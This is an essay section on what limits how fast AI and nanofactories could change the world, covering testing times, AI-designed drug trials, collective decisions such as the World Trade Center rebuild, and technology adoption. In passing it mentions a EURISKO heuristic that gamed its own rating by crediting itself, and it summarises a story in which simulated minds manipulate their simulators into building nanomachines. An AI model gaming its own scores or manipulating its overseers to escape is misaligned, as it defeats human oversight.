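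EURISKO's simulator followed the rules of the game, and the fleets only had to fight under those rules. A hip designer would not have that advantage, because biology has rules that nobody has written down, so a simulated hip can pass every test and still fail in a patient. Automatic scoring can also go wrong. One of EURISKO's rules of thumb reached the highest possible rating because it assigned itself part of the credit for every valuable discovery. Similarly, a program that searches through millions of simulated hips for the best score could choose one that scores well because of an error in the simulation.

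### How much evidence a better designer would need

Better designers could also save time by needing fewer tests. If a product takes n rounds of revision, each with a design time d and a testing time w, the total is

T = n × (d + w)

Developing the hip takes 30 months if it goes through ten rounds, each with a month of design and two months of testing. A machine that designs instantly would reduce this to 20 months. Getting much below that would require fewer rounds or shorter tests.

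*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a story to make an argument about the number of rounds. In a world where the average person is about as clever as a very bright student in ours, stars begin to flicker, one each second. After a month and a half, they have delivered about four million bits. People work out that the bits form a grid, and that it may be a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later, a second grid arrives, which supports this theory and rules out its main rival. After a few more, they have a good account of the physics of the world the pictures come from.

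In the story, that world contains slow and rather stupid aliens who are simulating ours. Humanity learns their psychology, gets access to their internet and reads their physics papers. It then persuades one of them to mix some vials that arrive in the post, and the contents assemble themselves into the first of several generations of nanomachines. All this takes three days in the aliens' time.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. Two frames are enough to estimate a speed, and a third shows that the speed is changing. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, but even within that limit, 20 perfectly chosen bits could pick out one possibility from a million.

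Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. An ordinary video could not settle whether it was right, because by the third frame the apple has fallen about two centimetres, and general relativity changes the prediction by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom. Likewise, a superintelligent hip designer might suspect at once that metal particles could harm tissue, but would still have to find out whether these particles did. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

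The humans in the story also think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, so three days for the aliens are half a billion years for them. They still have to wait for somebody to mix the vials and for each generation of machines to build the next. They save time largely by learning more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. This approach applies well to products. Hospitals have records of millions of hip operations, and a better reasoner could probably find patterns in them that would make some new tests unnecessary.

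### Five limits on what intelligence can do

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the time that tests take, although he wasn't writing about Yudkowsky's story. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that they would add very little. He asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else the task needs.

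First, it needs time in the outside world, as Max More argued in 1998. Cells grow at their own speed, and an animal experiment can take months. Many experiments must also be done in sequence, because each depends on the result of the one before.

Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The hip's designers would also lack the data they need if no patient had ever worn the new material.

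Some systems are also too chaotic to predict far ahead, however clever the forecaster. Amodei mentions the three-body problem, predicting how three stars or planets will move under one another's gravity. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about ten days. Living bodies, though not chaotic in quite this sense, have so many interacting processes that it is hard to predict the result of changing one.

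People also impose limits, for example by passing laws that require clinical trials or by refusing treatments. Amodei assumes a well-behaved AI would respect these limits. He thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of some technologies that work well, including nuclear power.

Finally, physical laws set minimums that no design can beat. Drexler calculates, as a promise of the technology, that molecular machines could remove 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere with several terawatts of power for ten years. They would need so much because concentrating a thinly spread gas takes energy. A better machine would waste less energy, but it could not use less than the thermodynamic minimum.

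Amodei thinks most of these limits would loosen with time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now need live animals to learn, or help design better trials. He also argues that a lack of ideas holds back much of biology more than a lack of experiments does. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that perhaps one such major discovery a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. He bases these estimates on his experience as a biologist, not on measurements.

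One participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that Amodei gives up too early. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter but its effects to level off because other things will limit them. The participant asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. The objection is fair for several of the five bottlenecks. Regulators can change their rules, and in April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, partly in favour of computer models and lab-grown tissue. The objection is weaker where the question is itself about time. The only direct way to learn whether a hip implant lasts 25 years is to wait 25 years. Any shortcut depends on an early sign that reliably predicts the late result, and establishing that the sign is reliable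 takes long-term data from earlier implants.

### Drugs designed by AI

Drug companies already use AI for design and then have to wait for trials, so their records give some idea of how much time fast design saves. The best-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico's software chose the enzyme TNIK as the target and generated molecules that might block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from choosing this target to naming a candidate drug. Companies often allow several years for these steps.

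The company named its candidate in early 2021 and had its first results from patients nearly four years later, in late 2024. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports those results. The trial, which mainly tested safety, gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Side effects were about as common at the lowest dose as with the placebo and somewhat more common at the two higher doses. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

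The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98 millilitres, while the 17 on the placebo lost 20. This is encouraging because the disease normally makes lungs worse. But the groups were so small that the 95% confidence intervals overlap, from 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. Only a larger and longer trial could show whether the drug slows the disease.

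If the software had finished the design in an afternoon, the results would have arrived about 18 months earlier, in 2023. That would matter to patients, but the rest of the work would still have taken nearly four years, and patients took the drug for only 12 weeks of that. Much of the remaining time went on animal studies, trials in healthy volunteers, permissions and recruitment, and biology determines the length of only some of these steps. A better-organised company with a more flexible regulator could probably have gone much faster with the same drug.

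AI may also have helped more with designing molecules than with understanding disease. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, about 40% had passed, which is close to average. Only a few drugs had got that far, so the second figure is very uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because a designer can calculate many of a molecule's properties, but nobody fully understands the biology that determines whether blocking a particular enzyme will help a sick person.

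Later results for two drugs differed. The company Recursion used AI to pick out an existing compound, REC-994, to treat a disease of the brain's blood vessels. In a trial of 62 patients, scans after a year suggested that it might be shrinking the lesions, but longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Chemists designed zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with heavy use of computer simulation. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported success in two large phase 3 trials that had begun about two years earlier.

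A nanofactory could make any of these drugs or devices in large quantities as soon as the design was finished, and AI could supply far more candidates than companies produce today. Just giving each of a thousand candidates a 71-patient trial like rentosertib's would take 71,000 patients, so somebody would have to choose which ones to try.

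## Deciding what to build

People choosing among a thousand drug candidates all want patients to get better, but a town with its first nanofactory may have no shared aim. If it has the materials and power to build a new riverfront, its residents still have to work out what they want from it, describe that precisely enough for a designer to work from, and agree on it with neighbours who want something else before anyone can start on the drawings.

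People can manage one of these tasks and fail at another. A couple may agree that they want a cosy kitchen but be unable to tell a designer what would make it cosy. Two neighbours may each know exactly where they want the fence between their gardens but disagree about where it should go.

At present, price settles many of these decisions. A family with $15,000 to spend on a kitchen can ignore most of the catalogue without asking whether it would like what is there, and a town that can afford only a plain concrete bridge has no reason to argue about a glass one. At Freitas's minimum of 30 cents a kilogram, a half-ton kitchen would cost $150. Price would then rule out almost nothing, and the family would have to choose by taste. People would have more to decide, but they would have less reason to decide carefully about anything they could easily replace, since a family that disliked its $150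 kitchen could make another one the next week.

### Getting a mother out of a burning building

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, to show how much an exact request can leave out. The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen event happens. Its user can also set the chance of a reset for each outcome. Before a fair coin toss, she might set it to 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Heads is then kept 1% of the time and tails 99%, so the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

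In the story, a man in a wheelchair has an Outcome Pump, and his elderly mother cannot get out of a burning building. The Pump doesn't understand English, so he scans her photograph and sets the device to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

He had asked for her to be far away but forgotten to ask that she be alive. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new condition rules out one bad way of granting the request but leaves the others open. A human rescuer doesn't need these conditions, because it would never occur to him to blow up the building.

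The son would also have to rank all the outcomes in between. He would rather have a monster carry his mother out than let her burn, but he would prefer a firefighter. He would probably accept the death of the family dog. He might not know whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or whether his answer would change if his mother had only 18 months to live. A complete request would include his judgement of every possible way to get her out, so Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

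In a note he added to the essay in 2024, Yudkowsky says he meant that human values contain a lot of information, and that anyone who wanted a machine to care about the right things would somehow have to get all of it into the machine's goals. He says people have misread the essay as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand those values.

A nanofactory is much less dangerous than the Outcome Pump because it follows a drawing and doesn't search for ways to satisfy a wish. An automatic designer does search. Suppose a family asks one for the house that needs the least heating. The best answer may have no windows. If the family insists on windows, the designer could give each room a pane the size of a playing card. If the family then sets a minimum window size, the designer might lower the ceilings to head height, since a low room holds less air to warm.

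In practice the family would look at the drawings and refuse. Recognising a bad result is far easier than listing everything that could be wrong with a house. If the Outcome Pump had shown the son the explosion first, he would never have pressed the button. The AI systems that Drexler describes in *The Platform* would rely on this kind of exchange, which could refine the designs and perhaps change people's aims. Language models can already fill in many details that people leave unsaid, such as the windows.

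Stating what one wants from a house or a chair might therefore take an afternoon. It would take longer where the drawings don't show the harm. A picture of the metal hip couldn't have shown that it would shed particles into the patient, and a beautiful model of a town's riverfront can't show that the new shops will empty the old high street in ten years.

### Wanting, liking and approving

Looking at designs helps only if people know what they will like. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) separates wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. In his example, a video game's graphics attract players, its gameplay keeps them playing, and its story gives them something to remember fondly. A designer who judged games only by sales would learn mainly what people want beforehand.

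A nanofactory could help here by letting a family make a trial kitchen, cook in it for a week and change whatever annoyed them. But some wishes take years to test, and faster manufacturing would not speed that up. Another commenter on the same essay describes a high-school student who wants to be a doctor because it would make her parents proud. She trains for more than ten years, starts work, and realises within a month that she hates it.

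Someone who knows what he values may still not know what to build. In the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, Nick Bostrom gave the example of a civilisation that wants as much pleasure as possible. How it should arrange the universe depends on which physical systems can feel pleasure, how much matter and energy each one needs, and whether a few large minds would feel more in total than many small ones. Bostrom added that people who worked this out in the abstract might still be unable to imagine what living in such a world would be like. If so, they couldn't check the design just by looking at it, as the family can with its house.

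Finding the best plan may also require an impossible amount of calculation. A plan with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 versions. If every choice affects all the others and there is no shortcut, a computer that checks a billion versions a second would need about 40 trillion years to find the best one. But a town that doesn't insist on the best can stop as soon as it finds a riverfront plan that most people like, and a civilisation can do the same if it is willing to settle for a very good future.

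Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would do if technology had solved all practical problems. They would lose their jobs, and he thinks many of their other activities could become pointless. People would not need to exercise if a pill had the same effect, or choose their own curtains if an AI could already predict which ones they would like best. Machines would then also decide what to build, which might take no time at all.

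Bostrom replies that people can still have goals that only their own efforts will meet. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole himself, so having a robot put it there wouldn't meet his goal. Someone who has promised to tend a friend's grave has to do it personally. If a town's residents want to plan their own riverfront, an instant plan from a machine would not give them what they want, however good it was. They are less likely to want to plan the drains themselves.

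### Thirteen years at the World Trade Center

When many people care about the same piece of land, agreement can take years. The twin towers of the World Trade Center in New York fell on 11 September 2001, and their main replacement, One World Trade Center, did not open until 3 November 2014.

| Period | Main activity | Length | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 to May 2002 | Clearing the site | 9 months | 5% |
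| June 2002 to April 2006 | Planning, design and negotiation | 47 months | 30% |
| April 2006 to November 2014 | Construction | 102 months | 65% |

In July 2002, planners showed the public six possible layouts. All six replaced roughly as much office space as had been lost, partly because the developer Larry Silverstein had a 99-year lease that gave him the right to rebuild it. More than 4,000 people came to a public meeting about them, and the response was so poor that the planners started again. They chose a master plan by the architect Daniel Libeskind in February 2003, and a design for the tower followed in December. In 2005 the police warned that a truck bomb on the road beside the tower could do too much damage, so the architects redesigned it. Meanwhile, Silverstein and the Port Authority, the public body that owned the land, argued about money and control. They reached a deal in April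 2006, and construction started within days.

New Yorkers thus learned something about what they wanted by seeing six layouts they disliked. The brief for the first tower lacked a security requirement, much as the son didn't specify that his mother should be alive. The owner and the developer also had to agree on who would pay for what.

Deciding and building were less separate than the table shows. Some of the 47 months were spent on engineering drawings that any skyscraper needs, and some decisions continued long after construction had begun. In June 2008 the Port Authority reported that 15 fundamental issues across the site were still unresolved.

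The rebuilding of 7 World Trade Center, across the street from the main site, helps to separate the time spent on design from the time spent on disagreement. The original building also collapsed on 11 September, and the same developer and the same lead architect replaced it. Construction started in May 2002, and the new tower opened in May 2006, less than a month after work began on One World Trade Center. The new tower was smaller and on a separate plot, nobody had died in the original building's collapse, and the city urgently needed the electrical substation in its base. Still, construction began only eight months after the collapse, so disagreement probably accounts for most of the extra time at the main site.

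If machines could have built One World Trade Center in a week, it would have opened in the spring of 2006, a little over four and a half years after the September 11 attacks instead of 13. Almost instant construction would therefore have made the whole process less than three times as fast. Cheap construction might also have shortened the argument over the site, since much of it was about rent, insurance money and office space, but it would not have settled what belonged on the ground where about 2,750 people had died.

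This is one building on an exceptionally painful site, so it is weak evidence of how long decisions take on a typical project. But it shows that deciding can take several years even in a rich city where people badly want to rebuild.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity should take much longer than that over its largest decisions. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sets out a plan in three phases. People would first reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes to a very low level. They would then spend a long time working out what they truly value, which Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only afterwards try to achieve it.

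*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's earlier statements of the idea. In one interview he imagined ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years, and in another he suggested perhaps a million. He argues that civilisation might last for billions of years, and 10,000 years out of one billion is 0.001%, the same share as seven hours in an 80-year life. He also argues that Aristotle thought carefully about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making moral mistakes that their descendants will find just as appalling.

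The stakes can be very large even when nobody is cruel or careless. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, compares two theories of what makes a population good. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. A critical-level view adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, so their lives are barely worth living, and the threshold is 5. Totalism gives this world a value of plus ten billion, and the critical-level view gives it minus 40 billion. If a civilisation followed totalism and filled a galaxy with such people, it would have created a disaster according to the critical-level view.

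The long reflection needn't delay meeting people's basic needs. MacAskill suggested that humanity might deal with poverty and other urgent problems first. He wants to postpone the decisions people couldn't reverse, such as how to settle other star systems. He would let AI systems supply arguments during the reflection, but thought it would be reckless to tell them to work out what was right and then do it.

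Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, doubts that anyone could separate the irreversible decisions from the rest. Millions of people make small local choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. The spread of the car, for example, made cities sprawl without anyone deciding that they should, and moving everybody back would now cost a huge amount. To prevent changes like this for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in ordinary life far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might go on forever.

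Hanson draws on Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, which argues that humanity might not be able to reach the necessary safety without making momentous and irreversible political decisions. The reflection is supposed to come before such decisions.

Hanson's argument is strong against a plan to freeze society but weaker against a pause on a few specific steps, and he accepts that people might slow change in limited areas for limited times. Ord's recent comments are closer to this narrower plan. In a 2026 reply to Dai, he described the long reflection as a continuation of the messy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and he was wary of formalising it because a formal process could get stuck. Society would keep changing if politics and religion carried on as usual. But somebody would still have to stop a company or country that wanted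 to take one of the forbidden steps, and Ord's description leaves open who.

Dai objects that more time won't be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overrate their own competence, compete for status, and fall for arguments that merely sound good. In his view, they need to correct these flaws before they can safely use extremely powerful technology. His main hope is that the moral progress humans have made over the centuries, for reasons nobody quite understands, might continue if no one gains the power to derail it. Ord replied that he would endorse reflection and correction as parts of the same thing. They may still disagree about the order. Ord's book puts safety before reflection, while Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until the correction is mostly finished, because flawed people could end the process early or steer it toward a terrible outcome.

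*For A Deep Reflection* accepts that freezing progress for 1,000 years isn't practical, but argues that AI could eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they would make in 1,000 years on their own. One reader replied that present AI systems aren't creative enough, and that people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas against the world are likely to go wrong. The arithmetic supports the second point. If each step in an argument has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that 100 independent steps are all right is only 37%. AI could produce the steps faster without making them any more reliable. The reader would let moral reflection and expansion into space happen at the same time.

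MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes a society that is on course for an excellent future but has not chosen its final form. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but gets a good education. His provisional list of what such a society would need includes very low risks of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, and material abundance. In this version, abundance comes before people decide what future to build and helps them decide.

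People wouldn't all have to agree, either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a world where people come to share the right moral view, and one where they agree only partly and trade or compromise over the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the second is the more likely route to a very good future. In an early interview, MacAskill imagined dividing the universe into ten billion equal shares and letting people trade them. Someone who cared most about art and someone who cared most about bliss could then both get much of what they wanted.

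### What can go ahead in the meantime

Most decisions are far smaller than these, and people don't have to finish making all of them before they build anything. Let c be the cost of going without a product for a month, and suppose that t months of discussion have a probability p of preventing a mistake that would cost L to put right. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × L > c × t

For the $150 kitchen, L is $150 and some trouble. Even if a month of thought had a 50% chance of preventing a bad choice, it would save the family only about $75 on average, and most families would pay that to avoid a month without a kitchen. For a dam that would flood a valley full of villages, L is enormous, because a nanofactory could build the villagers new houses but could not give them back the valley.

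Food, basic shelter and proven medicines need little debate because going without them does so much harm. After an earthquake, people would die during each month spent discussing the ideal tent, and a poor tent is easy to replace. People can also make many of the decisions beforehand, as the Red Cross did in the story of Desert Rose. Similarly, Drexler points out in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that government analysts can prepare plans their leaders don't yet support, so that the plans are ready if a crisis changes the leaders' minds.

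Deciding locally also saves time, because fewer people have to agree. A household can choose its kitchen without asking the town, and a town can plan its riverfront without asking the nation. Local decisions stop working when they affect people elsewhere. A town that builds a flood wall may push the water into the next town, and a household can't change its climate without changing everyone else's.

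For larger plans, Drexler proposes starting from a good outcome and working backwards to what it would require. Suppose the two towns on the river want no homes to flood in a once-in-a-century storm. One way is to let the river overflow onto empty land upstream, which would require paying the farmers who own it. Working backwards shows the towns that they need to talk to the farmers, whereas they might have built two walls if they had started by asking what their nanofactory could make.

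Drexler proposes having several AI systems draft competing plans and criticise one another's. People would choose among the plans with the help of other AI systems that pointed out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems would then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets, while others monitored the results so that people could revise the plan and, if necessary, the goal. This should make generating and comparing options much quicker. It would help less when people understand the options but want different ones.

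Drexler expects abundance to soften some of those disagreements. Suppose a country has half of the world's resources, total resources are about to grow a thousandfold, and each doubling is worth the same to it. If it keeps its half, its resources grow by a factor of 1,000. If it fights for 90% and wins, they grow by a further factor of 1.8. The first gain is about ten doublings and the second is less than one, so the first is worth nearly 12 times as much, and the country would be foolish to risk it for the second. The calculation assumes that the country cares about how much it has, not whether it has more than its neighbours. Drexler acknowledges that a country may still fear what its neighbours will do with their new wealth. He thinks cooperation would also need ways to verify that nobody is preparing an attack, and defences that work.

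Without that cooperation, a competitor may build first. In *AI Prospects*, Drexler writes that competition narrows people's choices in the near term, though new technology widens them later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the long reflection as an open research question and warns about racing to build superintelligent AI. If the important safety problems take years or decades to solve, countries in a race will find it very hard to stop for long enough, and they may solve only the easy ones. Competition can therefore remove the delay without improving the decision, and whoever builds first may decide for everyone else.

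Competition may also do some good. A reader of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* suspects that people have learned to reason together as well as they do only because of competition. Many present habits of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies were conquered or feared they would be. If that is right, people who no longer had to compete might deliberate badly even with all the time they wanted.

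Deciding what to build is a true bottleneck when a choice affects many people who can't opt out, when they can't easily undo it, and when nobody could have settled it beforehand. Choices about rivers, city centres, weapons and the settlement of space often meet these conditions, but few choices about consumer goods do. Some of the delay in such cases is useful, because people use the time to discover what they want or find a danger they had missed. At the World Trade Center, the public meeting and the police warning both delayed the project but probably led to a better result. A clearer agreement about who had the right to decide could have avoided much of the delay from the argument over rent and control.

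## Getting new products into use

Once people have agreed on a product and a nanofactory has made it, somebody still has to start using it. Suppose a new heating system for a block of flats costs almost nothing and uses half as much energy as the old boiler. The old boiler could still run for another ten years. The radiators suit the boiler's hotter water, so fitting the new system would mean replacing them and opening the walls. None of the town's heating engineers has fitted one. The landlord would have to arrange the work but would gain little from it, because the tenants pay the heating bills. The law may also protect the front of the building, where the outdoor unit would have to go.

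Adoption, when people and organisations start regularly using an available product, can stall at any of these points. The electric motor is the best-studied example.

### Forty years of electric factories

Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery a year later. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives the share of American factories' machine-driving power that came from electric motors:

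| Year | Electric share |
| --- | --- |
| 1899 | less than 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity at first. Only 3% had electric light in 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). He compared the dynamo with the computer, which had also spread for years without any obvious effect on productivity. In 1998, Max More used the same fact about computers to argue that the transition would be slow.

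Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long shaft under the ceiling of each factory floor, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath it. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when only one machine was in use.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so this reduced the total cost by less than 1%.

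The large gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed between them, and cranes could travel where the shafts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. As early as 1901, an engineering professor reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

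The gain took another two decades to appear in national figures. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that for about 30 years manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

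David and Wright think factories were slow to adopt electricity mainly because the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven factory can make a chair for $10 in wages, fuel and materials, and the owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory could make the chair for $8, but the building would add $3 per chair. The owner should keep the old factory, even though anyone building a first factory should choose electricity. Power companies did find it easier to sell to firms that were putting up new buildings.

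Other industries had to change too. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors. Power stations didn't supply most of the electricity that factories used until the following decade. Customers also needed help, so Detroit Edison lent them motors and installed them for free. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

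Motors were only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. David and Wright argue that this encouraged employers to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, and that high investment helped pay for new plants. They don't claim to separate these effects exactly.

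The chair example supports Vernor Vinge's prediction of "throw-away" infrastructure. If nanotechnology cut the cost of the new building from $3 to 30 cents per chair, a chair from the new factory would cost $8.30, and the owner should scrap the old factory at once. But even with cheap buildings, people would still have had to work out how to arrange the machines. Engineers were debating individual motors in the 1890s, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for some uses in 1926.

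### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. Technologies arrived an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely between countries and tended to be shorter for newer technologies.

These estimates come from graphs of a technology's use over time. The curve tends to have a similar shape in each country, so if one country's curve resembles another's but runs 30 years later, the technology probably arrived there 30 years later. A country can also adopt a technology early but use little of it, which lowers its curve. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) uses the curves' height to estimate how intensively 139 countries used 25 technologies.

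Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
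| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

According to the fitted trend, a technology invented a century later than another reaches countries in about a third of the time. The newest technologies probably make this trend look steeper than it is. The 4G data end in 2023, so they can't include a wait longer than 14 years, and countries that 4G had not reached by then are left out of the average.

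Solar power's long lag has a different cause. Fink and colleagues count its 56 years from the first silicon solar cell, and for decades after that, panels were far too expensive for ordinary use. Part of the lag was therefore spent improving the product. A nanofactory that made good, cheap panels from the start would remove that part of the wait.

Even after a technology reaches a country, its use takes time to spread. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as rich countries do. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, a rate that halves them in 17 years. The gaps have closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

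Mobile networks are an exception. Developing countries use 4G about 35% more intensively than rich ones, which Fink and colleagues attribute to skipping landlines. A place with no old system to replace can sometimes adopt the new one more fully. In their data, differences between technologies also explain about twice as much of the variation in adoption lags as differences between countries, so the average lag of 41 years is a poor forecast for any particular product.

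### The argument over "normal" AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to artificial intelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, so they expect its effects to be very large but to take decades. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate stages. During adoption, people first learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. An article from the publisher O'Reilly calls this last step the most time-consuming.

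Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages, because each stage has its own limits. A sepsis-prediction tool from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious about the next tool, however advanced.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to self-improving AI. They think a better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious. They also report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models until OpenAI made the software choose a model automatically, nearly a year after releasing the first of them. In that case, a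 small change to the product removed much of the delay.

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan today. The essay cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can work with a chatbot much as they would with an assistant, so they can start without new equipment or their employer's approval.

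The AI Futures Project also questions the limits on how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades, partly because safety limited how quickly companies could expand road tests. The project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a more efficient learner might need far less testing. This is a good point about learning to drive, but proving that a car is safe is harder. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than the average American driver. A thousand cars each covering 50,000 miles a year would take six years to drive that far, however quickly they had learned. A hundred thousand cars would take about three weeks, but someone would have to allow that many unproven cars on the road.

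In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is logically correct. Electric motors, for example, had little effect for decades and then transformed manufacturing within a decade.

The two sides also measure adoption differently. A slide presentation by Narayanan cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since one session with a chatbot could settle a country's tariffs. That seems correct for decisions and written work, but replacing a million roofs takes a lot of physical work. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and rebuilt factories.

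### What current figures show

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The later figure is about one in nine people worldwide, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. According to official figures, AI use is much less common among American firms than among American adults, 40% of whom were already using generative AI in August 2024.

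The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 the question covered only use "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in 2023 to about 10%. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%, mainly because the question was broader. Under the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

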